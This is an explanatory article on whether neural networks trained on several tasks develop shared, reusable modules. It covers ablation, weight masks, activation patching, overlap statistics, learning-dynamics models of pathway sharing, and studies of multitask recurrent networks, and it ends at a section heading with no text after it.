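# How similar learned procedures form reusable modules in neural and modular systems

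## What is a reusable module, and how can one be detected?

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. They pass numbers to one another through connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Training gradually changes the weights until the network does well on the tasks its designers chose, but the designers do not decide what each unit does. So when one network learns several tasks that all need the same operation, such as adding two numbers, it will not necessarily contain one shared part that adds for all of them. It may have learned several separate parts that each add, or it may reach the right answers without any part identifiable as an adder.

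Engineered systems mostly have such parts. A processor's adder, for example, does sums for many different programs. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), defines modularity with such systems in mind, as a correspondence between a system's strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform, so that each component has one purpose and serves it consistently. Researchers disagree on how far ordinary networks develop this structure through training alone, partly because they disagree about what counts as a part and what counts as proof.

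### One adder, two adders or none

For example, a network might have to learn a sum task, which takes a and b and returns a+b, and a product task, which takes a, b and c and returns (a+b)×c.

Training could leave the network with one adder, a single group of weights that computes a+b. The result goes straight to the output in the sum task and to a multiplier in the product task. Training could also produce two adders in separate weights, each learned from scratch. Or there may be no separable adder. The network might solve the product task as a×c + b×c, in which case a+b never appears as an intermediate result, or it might rely on a mix of partial rules and memorized answers.

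On the training examples all three networks can be equally accurate. They differ in how much data they need and in what they can do next. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, use a similar pair, a×b and (c+d)×e, to explain why. A network with one multiplier trains it on the data of both expressions, and since c+d takes larger values than a does, the multiplier also learns to handle a wider range of numbers than a×b alone would have taught it. (The small networks in their own experiments, when they had to do the same addition twice, mostly learned it twice.)

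A few terms distinguish these cases. A procedure, or subroutine, such as addition, is a learned sequence of operations that turns inputs into outputs for some purpose. A module is a part of a system that performs an identifiable function and is partly separable from the rest. Specialisation means that different parts perform different functions. Reuse means that the same part performs the same function in more than one task. Duplication means that several parts have each learned the same function. Consolidation means that one procedure replaces several similar ones in all their uses, during or after training.

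Csordás and colleagues treat specialisation and reuse as separate properties, each a matter of degree. For example, the network with two adders can be perfectly specialised, with one part for each job, and still reuse nothing. A network could also use all the same weights for every task, which would be a great deal of sharing with no specialisation.

"Modularity" has two meanings. Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. Functional modularity means that groups of units do distinct jobs, however they are wired. Béna (2026), in *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, complains that definitions vary with the observer's field. This matters here because one kind of modularity does not guarantee the other. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource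 constraints*, studied toy networks whose structure they could control, and found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. Sharp structural borders are also not always desirable, because two distinct functions may need to exchange a lot of information. For example, knowing what an object is helps in working out where it is. The question about the adder concerns function, so its wiring is at most a clue to the answer.

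### How researchers look for parts

The simplest approach is to sort units into groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, score every pair of units in a layer for similarity and then search for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that falls between units of the same group, minus the share expected by chance. The resulting groups depend on how similarity is defined. Two units can be similar "upstream", because they respond to the same inputs, or "downstream", because they affect the output in the same way. In the sum task, a unit that tracks a and a unit that tracks b have little upstream similarity, because the two numbers vary independently, but they are similar downstream because both change the same total. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the clusters produced by the two kinds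 of measure. Clustering therefore suggests candidate modules, but finding out what a candidate does requires an intervention.

The oldest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and seeing which behaviour suffers. Neurologists have long reasoned this way from brain injuries. Their strongest evidence is the double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms task A but not task B, while damage to another region does the reverse. Ablating part of a network requires a control, because removing almost anything does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablate circuits, which are the subsets of a model's components that cause particular behaviours. They compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and mix of component types. They calculate necessity by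 subtracting the accuracy after removing the circuit from the accuracy after removing the random set, then dividing by the original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% without the random set and to 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

A learned weight mask locates the part of a network that performs a chosen function, whereas ablation starts with a part and tests what it does. Csordás and colleagues train a network normally and then freeze its weights. They choose a target function, such as addition, and attach to each weight a switch that keeps or removes it. They train only the switches, on addition examples, with a penalty for every weight kept, which leaves a subnetwork that can add. The switches must be all-or-nothing because a mask that could scale weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. Inverting the mask, so that it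 removes exactly the weights it had kept, provides a second test. If the network can then no longer add but can still multiply, the removed weights were needed for addition but not for multiplication.

The masks apply to weights rather than units because a unit may do little more than pass a signal along. Two tasks can send signals through the same unit but compute with entirely different weights on either side of it.

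All of these methods look at single units or single weights, and that can be the wrong grain. The activity of a layer is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a network may store a quantity along a diagonal direction that belongs to no unit in particular. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and must answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

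h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This rule always works because the inputs (1, 1) give 1.88 and no other pair gives more than 1.28. We can test whether h₁ stores the first input, x₁, by running the network on (0, 1) while forcing h₁ to 0.60, its value on (1, 1). If h₁ stored x₁, the network should behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false". If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the two new axes hold x₁ and x₂ exactly, and the same swap along the x₁ axis makes the network answer "true".

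These swaps are called interchange interventions or activation patching. Distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues propose, finds a suitable rotation by the same gradual adjustment that trains a network. The choice of axes can reverse the conclusion about whether a network is modular. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks with no computation in common, they scored how cleanly ablation could break one and spare the other. In networks with tanh units, whose output levels off smoothly at both ends, the score was 0.00 for groups of single units and 0.08 after a more careful search for groups. It rose to 0.37 when they rotated the axes first, and to 0.47 when they also skewed them.

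A freer search may find a match merely because it has so many candidates to choose from. Saha and colleagues limit how far their method can distort the space and run the ablations on data that the search did not use. That helps, but researchers usually begin such searches by guessing an algorithm and then look for a place in the network where it fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether this kind of explanation is unique.

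### Measuring overlap

Once a method has produced a set of parts for each task, the usual next step is to ask how far the sets coincide. The Jaccard overlap of two sets A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical sets).

An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose two tasks each rely on 8 of the 64 experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many parallel subnetworks, or experts, and uses only a few at a time. If both sets were random, each expert in one set would have an 8/64 chance of being in the other, so the sets would share 8 × 8/64 = 1 expert on average. Two sets that share one expert contain 15 different experts between them, so their overlap is 1/15, or about 0.07. About a third of random pairs would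 share no experts, and roughly one in eighteen would share three or more, for an overlap of at least 0.23. The overlap expected by chance also grows with the size of the sets. Two random sets of 32 out of 64 share 16 experts on average, for an overlap of about 0.33.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) makes the proper comparison, testing the overlap of each of 19,900 pairs of circuits against the overlap of random sets of the same sizes. Another check is to vary the cutoff. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranks a language model's neurons by their importance for arithmetic in symbols, in code and in word problems, then measures the overlap between the tops of the three lists at many cutoffs. If the shared neurons were a generic pool, the overlap should climb steadily as more of each list is included. It did not, and the paper infers that there is a compact shared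 core, with neurons further down the lists increasingly specific to one format.

In practice, overlap also has a ceiling well below 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports mean overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits from different variants of the same task. The search method can affect overlap more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.23, whereas one of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

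Jaccard overlap also understates reuse when one task contains the other. Suppose the adder takes 100 weights, the multiplier takes another 400, and the product task uses both. The sum task then shares all of its weights with the product task, but the overlap is only 100/500 = 0.2. For such cases, Csordás and colleagues add a measure that divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 in this example.

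### Four levels of evidence

Claims of reuse rest on evidence of very different strength. Four levels are worth telling apart:

1. The same parts are active in both tasks.
2. Both tasks fail without those parts.
3. The parts perform the same operation in each task.
4. The parts work in a task they were not trained on.

A unit can be active during a task (level 1) without being needed for it (level 2). For example, a unit may respond whenever digits appear in the input, and so be active in both the sum and product tasks, but if later layers ignore it, removing it changes nothing. Ablation can also make a part look unnecessary when the network normally uses it. If the network has a spare copy of its adder, the spare may take over when the original is removed.

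In practice, the hardest step is from showing that both tasks need a part (level 2) to showing that the part performs a common operation in both (level 3). Suppose both tasks use a part that turns an internal number into printed digits. This part is active in both tasks, and both fail without it, so it would pass the first two levels even though it does no adding and the network might have a separate adder for each task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) has this problem because both of its tasks end in a yes-or-no answer. The paper acknowledges that its comparison cannot distinguish shared weighing of evidence from shared processing of the answer. In the addition example, one remedy is to ablate the same part in a third task that has the same answer format but needs no addition.

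Li and Subramani ran a broader check of this sort on language models, using circuits built from large components. Most of what they ablated mattered to nearly every task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, or 5.4 points more with their other method of finding circuits.

Knowing exactly which parts a task needs may reveal little about what those parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip of an early Atari console and removed its transistors one at a time to see whether three video games would still start. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games when removed and 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others stopped only one game. The chip's design is public, and it shows that transistors implement simple functions,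 such as adders, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Level 3 requires a different experiment, which moves an intermediate result from one task into the other. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They took the model's internal state on "6+8=" and inserted its relevant directions into a question about months. If the model works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, it should convert the imported 14 to February. The predicted answer appeared in at least 40% of cases for each of months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, inserting the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. A part that only formatted answers could not produce this pattern, because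 the answer formats of the two tasks differ. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, notes that a related experiment had to enlarge the internal signals to many times their natural size to steer the model's sums directly.

A part that performs the same operation in two tasks may still not work in a new one (level 4). Suppose that one adder serves both the sum task and the product task, and that a and b always lay between 0 and 99 in training. If a new task asks for a+b+c, the adder must take its own output as an input, and that output can be as large as 198, although its operands in training never exceeded 99. The network must also route the output back to the adder in a form the adder can use, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that this routing is the harder thing to learn.

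Overlap may still be informative about new cases. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that shared circuits help predict whether a model's arithmetic carries over from digits to words. This is a correlation, and success on a new task is not enough for level 4 either, because the network may have solved the task with other parts. The experimenter must also ablate the supposed module in the new task and show that the new skill is lost.

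## Why would training merge similar procedures?

A network with one adder and a network with two can give the same answers, and ordinary training scores only the answers. If training still tends to produce one adder, the reason must be either the way the weights change during training or some penalty on the extra copy. The first explanation is better developed. A part that serves several tasks receives a training signal from all of them, so it may be fully learned before separate parts have started to form.

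### The race between pathways

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. If several tasks use the same weight, their contributions to its gradient add up.

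*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses gated deep linear networks. A unit in a linear network only adds up its weighted inputs. The gates switch units or connections on and off for different examples, so each task has its own pathway through the network, and pathways for different tasks can share weights.

A simplified version fits in a few lines. Suppose a pathway multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its overall strength is w = ab. K tasks use it, all of them need the same strength s, and each adds ½(s − w)² to the loss. Summing the K gradients gives

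da/dt = Kb(s − w)

db/dt = Ka(s − w).

If a and b start out equal they stay equal, and the strength of the pathway obeys

dw/dt = 2Kw(s − w).

Because w appears on the right-hand side, a weak pathway grows slowly at first, then fast, and levels off as it approaches s. Starting from w₀, it reaches half of s after a time

t = ln((s − w₀)/w₀) / (2Ks).

With s = 1 and w₀ = 0.001, that takes about 3.5 units of time for a pathway with one task and 0.9 for a pathway with four.

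The difference in speed matters most when both kinds of pathway are in the same network. Suppose all K tasks use a shared pathway of strength u, and each task also has a private pathway of strength v. The output for each task is the sum of the two, so both stop growing once u + v = s. Until then,

du/dt = 2Ku(s − u − v)

dv/dt = 2v(s − u − v).

The shared pathway always grows K times as fast as a private one relative to its size, so when the private pathways have grown by a factor of x, the shared one has grown by a factor of xᴷ. With four tasks (K = 4) and every pathway starting at 0.001, growth stops when 0.001x⁴ + 0.001x = 1, which gives x ≈ 5.6. The private pathways end at 0.006 and the shared one at 0.994. The private pathways could have learned the task, but the shared one removed the error before they had grown much. Even with two tasks, the shared pathway ends up with 97% of the strength.

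This outcome depends on small starting weights. If every pathway starts at 0.3 instead, the four-task network has little left to learn, and the private pathways keep 36% of the strength.

### What the exact equations change

Saxe and colleagues' own example is a routing problem. There are M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and each of the M² pairings is a task. The underlying mapping is the same every time. A signal passes through weights specific to its kind of input, then through hidden weights that tasks may share, then through weights specific to its kind of output. Let B₁ be the strength of the input and output weights, B₂ the strength of the hidden weights, and P the number of tasks that run through each hidden pathway. In suitable units of time,

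dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂(S − B₁²B₂D)

dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁²(S − B₁²B₂D).

S measures how strongly the inputs predict the targets, and D measures how much the inputs vary. The bracket is the remaining error, like (s − w) above, and M² appears only because the loss is an average over tasks instead of a sum.

More sharing still speeds up learning, but by less than in the simplified version. When two kinds of input and two kinds of output share a hidden pathway, the pathway serves four tasks (P = 4), but each input weight serves only two of them, which is where the √P comes from. For small starting weights, the equations imply that the speed of the whole pathway rises roughly as P^⅔. With four tasks, the pathway therefore learns about 2.5 times as fast as with one, compared with four times in the simplified equation.

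Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on only some of the pairings. Once each kind of input had appeared with about 40% of the kinds of output, training reliably produced the shared solution, and the network could handle pairings left out of training. They found a similar threshold with real images, including 10,000 tasks made by combining 100 ways of scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits with 100 ways of scrambling the labels. Networks with large starting weights also reached zero training error but failed on the new pairings. Their random initial connections were already rich enough to fit the training tasks, so their internal representations hardly changed and never became common to the different inputs.

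These results rely on strong assumptions. The units are linear, and the equations are exact only if the data for all the pathways share a set of axes and the weights start out aligned with them. Most importantly, the researchers set the gates by hand for every example, including those from untrained pairings, so the network did not have to learn where to send its signals. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) argues that an ordinary two-layer linear network can represent such gates in its second layer, but that argument does not address whether the network would learn them.

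In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) study ReLU networks, which don't need hand-set gates. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, so it acts as its own gate. Their network receives an object and one of three contexts, and must list the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. Training produced the equivalent of one pathway that is always active and three more that are each active in two of the three contexts. No unit was specific to a single context, whereas an engineer might have built one common module and one module per context.

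Jarvis and colleagues prove that sharing pathways across contexts in this way is the fastest-learning arrangement available to a one-hidden-layer network on their task. A pathway confined to one context sees fewer examples, so it receives a weaker learning signal. With five contexts, each of the more selective pathways was active in four. Training can therefore favour reuse without producing clean modules. Each of these pathways also contributes to outputs that are wrong for the current context, and the other pathways learn to cancel the errors. If we ablated one, we would expect damage in several contexts, but it would be hard to identify a single function for that pathway.

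### When modules specialise

The same pull can merge functions that should stay separate. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) study this in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*. Each object in their study is described by features that many objects share, such as size, shape and colour, and by an identity code unique to that object. The network must produce some outputs that follow from the features and others that it has to memorise for each object.

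Three two-valued features give eight possible objects. A module that sees only the features and the outputs that depend on them can usually learn the whole rule from a few objects. Three chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. Learning the memorised outputs requires all eight. Generalisation therefore depends on learning the feature-dependent outputs separately, so that identity codes don't affect them. Jarvis and colleagues call such a mapping systematic.

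They prove that a fully connected linear network trained by gradient descent from small random weights never learns a systematic mapping on any dataset of this mixed kind. The identity code of a red object predicts "red" just as reliably as its colour does, and gradient descent uses both. Using both even speeds up learning, because the network learns stronger signals faster. By their formulas, if each object has one identity code that is as strong as a feature, the combined signal is 9/8 as strong as the signal from features alone. After training, a ninth of each feature-based output comes from the object's identity, or a third if the identity codes are twice as strong.

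The definition is strict, since any influence of identity counts as failure, but even a ninth can hurt performance substantially when examples are few. In one simulation, a network trained on three of the eight objects did badly on the other five, even on the outputs that the features fully determine.

Splitting the network into modules helps only if each module gets the right inputs and outputs. Giving each of the two kinds of output its own hidden layer helps only partly, because the identity codes still reach the module for features. The mapping becomes systematic when one module receives only features and produces only feature-based outputs, while another handles identities. If the designer assigns even some of the memorised outputs to the wrong module, the mapping is no longer systematic.

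A test with images gave similar results. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to identify both the separate digits and the whole number, which had one of 1,000 unrelated labels. In a single network, the error on the digits could not settle until the error on the whole numbers had fallen far enough, and the network did not label the digits well in new images. A network with two parallel halves, one for each kind of label, identified the digits in new images almost without error. Both halves received the same image, which was probably good enough because an image has no separate identity code attached.

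In all these cases, a person who knew the structure of the problem chose the division. Jarvis and colleagues do not explain how a network could find it, although other theorists have proved that training can recover the right modules under certain conditions.

### The cost of a second copy

Another argument for sharing appeals to economy. Suppose we had to write down everything a system does, as briefly as possible. If a procedure takes L symbols and N tasks need it, N separate copies cost NL. We could instead write it once and have each task call it. A call takes r symbols, to specify where the inputs come from and where the result goes, so the total is L + Nr. Sharing is cheaper when

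r < L(N − 1)/N.

For example, if five tasks use an adder of 100 symbols and each call to it takes 10, five copies take 500 symbols, while one copy with five calls takes 150. If two tasks use a procedure of 12 symbols and each call takes 8, two copies take 24 symbols, while one copy with two calls takes 28, so writing the procedure twice is shorter. With only two uses, sharing saves symbols if a call is less than half as long as the procedure, but with a great many uses, a call can be nearly as long as the procedure.

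The same calculation applies to procedures that are similar but not identical. If each call must also include a correction of d symbols, sharing takes L + N(r + d) symbols. For the five tasks, sharing takes fewer symbols until the corrections reach 70 symbols each, so an ideal compressor would merge procedures that differ a good deal. Some systems that write programs, such as DreamCoder, apply this kind of calculation directly to their code.

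Gradient descent on an ordinary loss does not push a network to merge similar procedures, because the loss contains no term for length. In the model with shared and private pathways, every combination with u + v = s has zero loss and zero gradient. A network that has already learned two adders could merge them without losing accuracy, but the gradient would not push it to. Removing the spare copy would not save space either, since the network has a fixed number of weights.

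Training can reach a more complicated solution before a simpler one. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network to sort four points into two classes separated by a gap of 2Δ along one axis. The network could use two pathways to separate the classes with a flat boundary, or it could ignore the gap and use four pathways, one for each point. When Δ was below about 0.82, the four-pathway solution was faster to learn, and the network adopted it.

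A penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, brings training somewhat closer to the economic ideal. In the simplified model, a pathway of strength w has two weights whose squares sum to 2w. One shared pathway therefore incurs a penalty of 2s, and K private ones incur 2Ks, so training now has a reason to consolidate. Still, the size of the weights is only a rough substitute for length. Two half-strength pathways that all the tasks use incur the same penalty as one at full strength, although they take longer to describe. (Experimenters have also tried penalties on activity and on wiring, as well as goals that change during training.)

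### Similar but unequal tasks

The tasks so far have all needed exactly the same procedure. Suppose instead that one task needs a pathway of strength 1 and another needs 0.6. Training on either task strengthens the shared pathway until it reaches 0.6. After that, the first task keeps strengthening it while the second weakens it. With no other pathways, it would settle at 0.8, which is 0.2 too weak for the first task and 0.2 too strong for the second. Private pathways for each task can correct these errors if the network has spare units and a signal indicating which task it is doing. These corrections tend to develop late because smaller errors drive slower growth. We would then expect a common core with separate adjustments for each task.

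Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how complete the sharing is in a related case. They consider the direction in a network's internal space that distinguishes squares from circles, first among red objects and then among blue ones. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, α, is 1 if the network represents shape in the same way for both colours and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Let νₓ measure how far the effect of shape on the inputs depends on colour, relative to the part that does not, and let ν_y do the same for the targets. In their linear model, training ends at

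α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

If shape has the same effect on the targets for every colour, ν_y is 0 and the alignment α is 1, however messy the inputs are. If νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 1/9, α is only 0.5. Alignment can also rise above its final value during training and then fall. When the common part of the data is stronger than the differences between the colours, the network learns the common part first and the differences later.

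Real networks have many weights, and two tasks may agree about some and conflict over others. *CORTEX* (2026), which proposes a way to give language models shared and specialised parts, includes a formula for the net effect. If two equally weighted tasks have gradients g₁ and g₂, a small joint step of size η changes the loss of the first task by approximately

−(η/2)(g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂).

The first term always helps. The second does harm when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, and it can outweigh the first. For example, if g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−4, 1), then g₁·g₁ is 5 and g₁·g₂ is −7. The joint step raises the first task's loss by η and lowers the second task's loss by 5η. Both gradients have the same value for the second weight, so the harm comes entirely from the first weight. Giving each task its own copy of the first weight would remove the conflict and leave the second weight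 shared.

Researchers usually measure such conflict by the cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when they oppose each other. This is only indirect evidence about procedures. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) points out that two gradients may differ merely because they come from different examples. In its tests on molecules, gradient similarity was no longer significantly related, in the statistical sense, to actual benefit when the tasks shared fewer than 30% of their molecules. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) compares several designs for networks that do multiple vision tasks, and reports that better-aligned gradients did not always bring better performance. The levels of conflict in these designs also became more similar as training went on.

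The training method also affects how much tasks interact. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it makes several attempts and receives scores for them. In the paper's idealised model, every gradient contains a component common to all tasks. Fine-tuning averages the gradients, which preserves this component. The reinforcement-learning method weights attempts by how far they scored above or below average. These weights sum to zero, so the common component cancels and different tasks have nearly independent gradients. That would reduce interference, but by the logic of the race between pathways, it might also weaken the pull towards a shared pathway.

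A network that learns two tasks in sequence often forgets the first most severely when the tasks are moderately similar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) found this in most settings for a network trained to imitate one fixed network and then another, even though it had separate output weights for each. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) offers an explanation. If the tasks are identical, the network can reuse the unit it has already trained without changing it. If they are very different, it typically trains a spare unit and leaves the old one almost intact. If they are moderately similar, the old unit is partly useful for the second task, so training adjusts it, which damages performance on the first task, and uses the spare unit to make up the difference.

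## Do small networks trained on many tasks share parts without being told to?

Small, ordinary networks sometimes share parts between tasks without researchers choosing which pathways each task can use, but sometimes they learn the same procedure separately for each task. Recurrent networks that learn many short cognitive tasks use one memory mechanism for several of them, whereas networks that learn to add two separate pairs of numbers mostly learn addition twice. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the tasks have inputs and outputs in common. The race between pathways suggests that tasks with a common procedure will come to share it, but in the main model of that race, researchers chose each task's available pathways by hand.

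### One network, 20 tasks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, so it can carry information from one moment to the next. In 2019, a group of neuroscientists trained one such network, with 256 recurrent units, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In the simplest task, the network must respond in the direction it is given, and in "anti" tasks it must respond in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to remember a direction through a delay, decide which of two stimuli is stronger, or judge whether two stimuli match. Stimuli arrive through two separate channels, called modalities, and a "rule" input indicates the current task. The neuroscientists mixed all 20 tasks together during training and did not explicitly reward the network for sharing parts between tasks.

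The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the stimuli in each task. The units fell into a dozen or so clusters, each involved in a different subset of tasks. The researchers then silenced groups of units to see which tasks the network performed worse. Two of the tasks present stimuli in both modalities but require a decision about only one of them. One group of units was necessary for the modality 1 version and another for the modality 2 version, while silencing a third group impaired performance on all the decision tasks. The network therefore had separate parts for selecting the relevant input and a shared part that was necessary for all the decision tasks.

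This is evidence at level 2, since several tasks fail without the same units, but it does not establish that those units perform the same operation in each task. A further test suggested that they might. The researchers gave the network the rule input for the anti task, plus the one for a delayed response, minus the one for an immediate response. The network then performed the delayed anti task well, as if the difference between the last two inputs meant "add a delay". The same arithmetic failed for the stimulus-matching tasks.

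Clusters did not always form. The group trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output, made the most difference. Softplus and ReLU units have outputs that are never negative and have no upper limit, and more than 80% of the networks that used them had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks that used tanh or a non-negative version of tanh had only two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed.

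### Fixed points and attractors

These results left open why silencing a cluster damaged some tasks and spared others. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the answer in the way the network's state moves over time. Leaving out noise, the state of their networks obeys

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + Vu + b).

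Here h lists the activity of every unit, u lists the inputs, W and V are weights, b is a set of constants, σ is the activation function and τ sets how fast the activity changes. A fixed point is a state at which the right-hand side is zero, so the network stays there while its inputs are constant. A fixed point is stable, and counts as an attractor, if nearby states move towards it, and is unstable if they move away.

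A single unit is enough to show how this can produce a memory. Suppose that

dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h + u).

With no input (u = 0), the unit has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. The one at 0 is unstable, so a state of 0.1 climbs to 0.96 and a state of −0.1 falls to −0.96. An input of u = 1 leaves only one fixed point, close to 1, and the state moves there from any starting value. When the input ends, the state settles at 0.96 and stays there, so the unit stores the fact that the input occurred without any change in its weights.

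A network can store a choice between two categories with two attractors. To store a direction, which can take any value around a circle, it needs a continuous ring of fixed points, called a ring attractor. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a pattern of movement around fixed points that carries out a particular computation. A motif may count as a module, but it is defined by how the network's state changes rather than by a list of units.

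### One ring for several tasks

The simplest example is the MemoryPro task, in which the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay and then responds in that direction. Before the stimulus, the network's state rests at a fixed point in the centre of a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus pushes the state outwards to a position that depends on the direction. When the stimulus disappears, the state settles on the ring, where its position stores the direction. During the delay, the ring lies at right angles to the output weights, so the stored direction does not affect the output. The signal to respond rotates the ring so that the stored direction does affect the output.

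MemoryAnti is identical to MemoryPro except that the response must be in the opposite direction. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on both tasks and found that the dynamics differ only during the stimulus, when each task has its own stable fixed point. An unstable fixed point lies between the two, and the rule input determines which side of it the network's state moves to. Afterward, both tasks use the same ring, where position represents the response direction. A stimulus at 90 degrees in MemoryAnti should therefore bring the state to the same part of the ring as a stimulus at 270 degrees in MemoryPro.

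To check that this was one ring and not two similar ones, the researchers blended one task's rule input into the other's in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. If the fixed points shift smoothly and never appear, vanish or change between stable and unstable, the two tasks probably use the same mechanism. The ring met this condition. Driscoll and colleagues point out that failing the test would not prove the mechanisms are separate, because a break along one route between the inputs does not rule out a smooth route elsewhere.

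A small network might share a ring only because it lacks room for two. The researchers therefore trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise that might have made a second ring a disadvantage. These networks still shared motifs.

This evidence comes close to level 3 because it is about what the shared part does. The ring holds a direction during the delay in both tasks, which a part that only formatted the answer would not do. A more direct test, equivalent to the language-model experiment with sums and months, would move a stored direction from one task into the other and check the response.

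### Fifteen tasks and selective damage

Driscoll and colleagues studied networks trained on 15 tasks. They split each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and compared the units involved. Periods that required similar computations generally used similar groups of units. For example, responses from memory used a different group from responses to a stimulus that had just appeared. The pattern was similar across 48 combinations of settings, with three networks for each. It was much weaker in untrained networks, so it did not come simply from the design of the inputs.

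Several tasks that required the network to remember a direction shared a ring attractor. Two tasks about categories shared a pair of point attractors, which stored only the category of the first stimulus, much like the single unit above. Other tasks shared very little. For example, the network's internal state moved in mostly different directions during a task that required a delayed response away from the stimulus and one that required an immediate response towards it. A few task periods, including those for deciding immediately whether two stimuli matched, had clusters of their own.

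The researchers then silenced clusters and tracked both the fixed points and performance. Silencing one cluster affected only tasks with a delayed response. In both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the state still moved to almost the same place during the stimulus, but the ring no longer rotated properly when it was time to respond. Silencing a cluster involved in anti responses distorted the fixed points of MemoryAnti but left those of MemoryPro almost unchanged. Each cluster supported a particular motif, so silencing it impaired only the tasks that used that motif.

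The clusters do not match the motifs perfectly. The cutoff for separating clusters is arbitrary, and Driscoll and colleagues silenced two neighbouring clusters together in two of the six lesions they present.

### Learning a task through one new input

If the motifs are reusable, a network that already has the right ones should be able to learn a new task without changing them. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, froze all the existing weights, and then taught the networks MemoryAnti by training only the weights from a new rule input. A network of 256 units has 256 of these new weights, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights.

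Whether and how quickly networks learned MemoryAnti depended on what they had learned before. Networks trained on just two tasks, MemoryPro and a delayed anti task without a memory period, learned it about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Those two tasks together contain the necessary motifs. Networks whose two earlier tasks included no anti response, or that had no earlier training, learned much more slowly or failed. Each condition had five networks.

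Some networks with no experience of anti responses eventually learned MemoryAnti by forming a new motif for the stimulus period, even though their weights were frozen. A new input can apparently produce new dynamics from old weights, so frozen weights alone do not prove that a network is reusing an old motif. These networks still reused the existing memory ring. In networks with suitable experience, blending the rule inputs showed that both the anti motif and the ring came from earlier tasks.

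This is the closest any of these experiments comes to level 4. The old parts work in a task that did not train them, and the comparison between training histories shows that having the right parts matters. Reaching level 4 would require damaging the ring in a network that had learned MemoryAnti this way and confirming that the new skill disappeared. Reuse also had limits. Networks learned two stimulus-matching tasks less well through a new rule input than through full training, which makes sense because those tasks depended on motifs that no other task required.

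### Two additions, two adders

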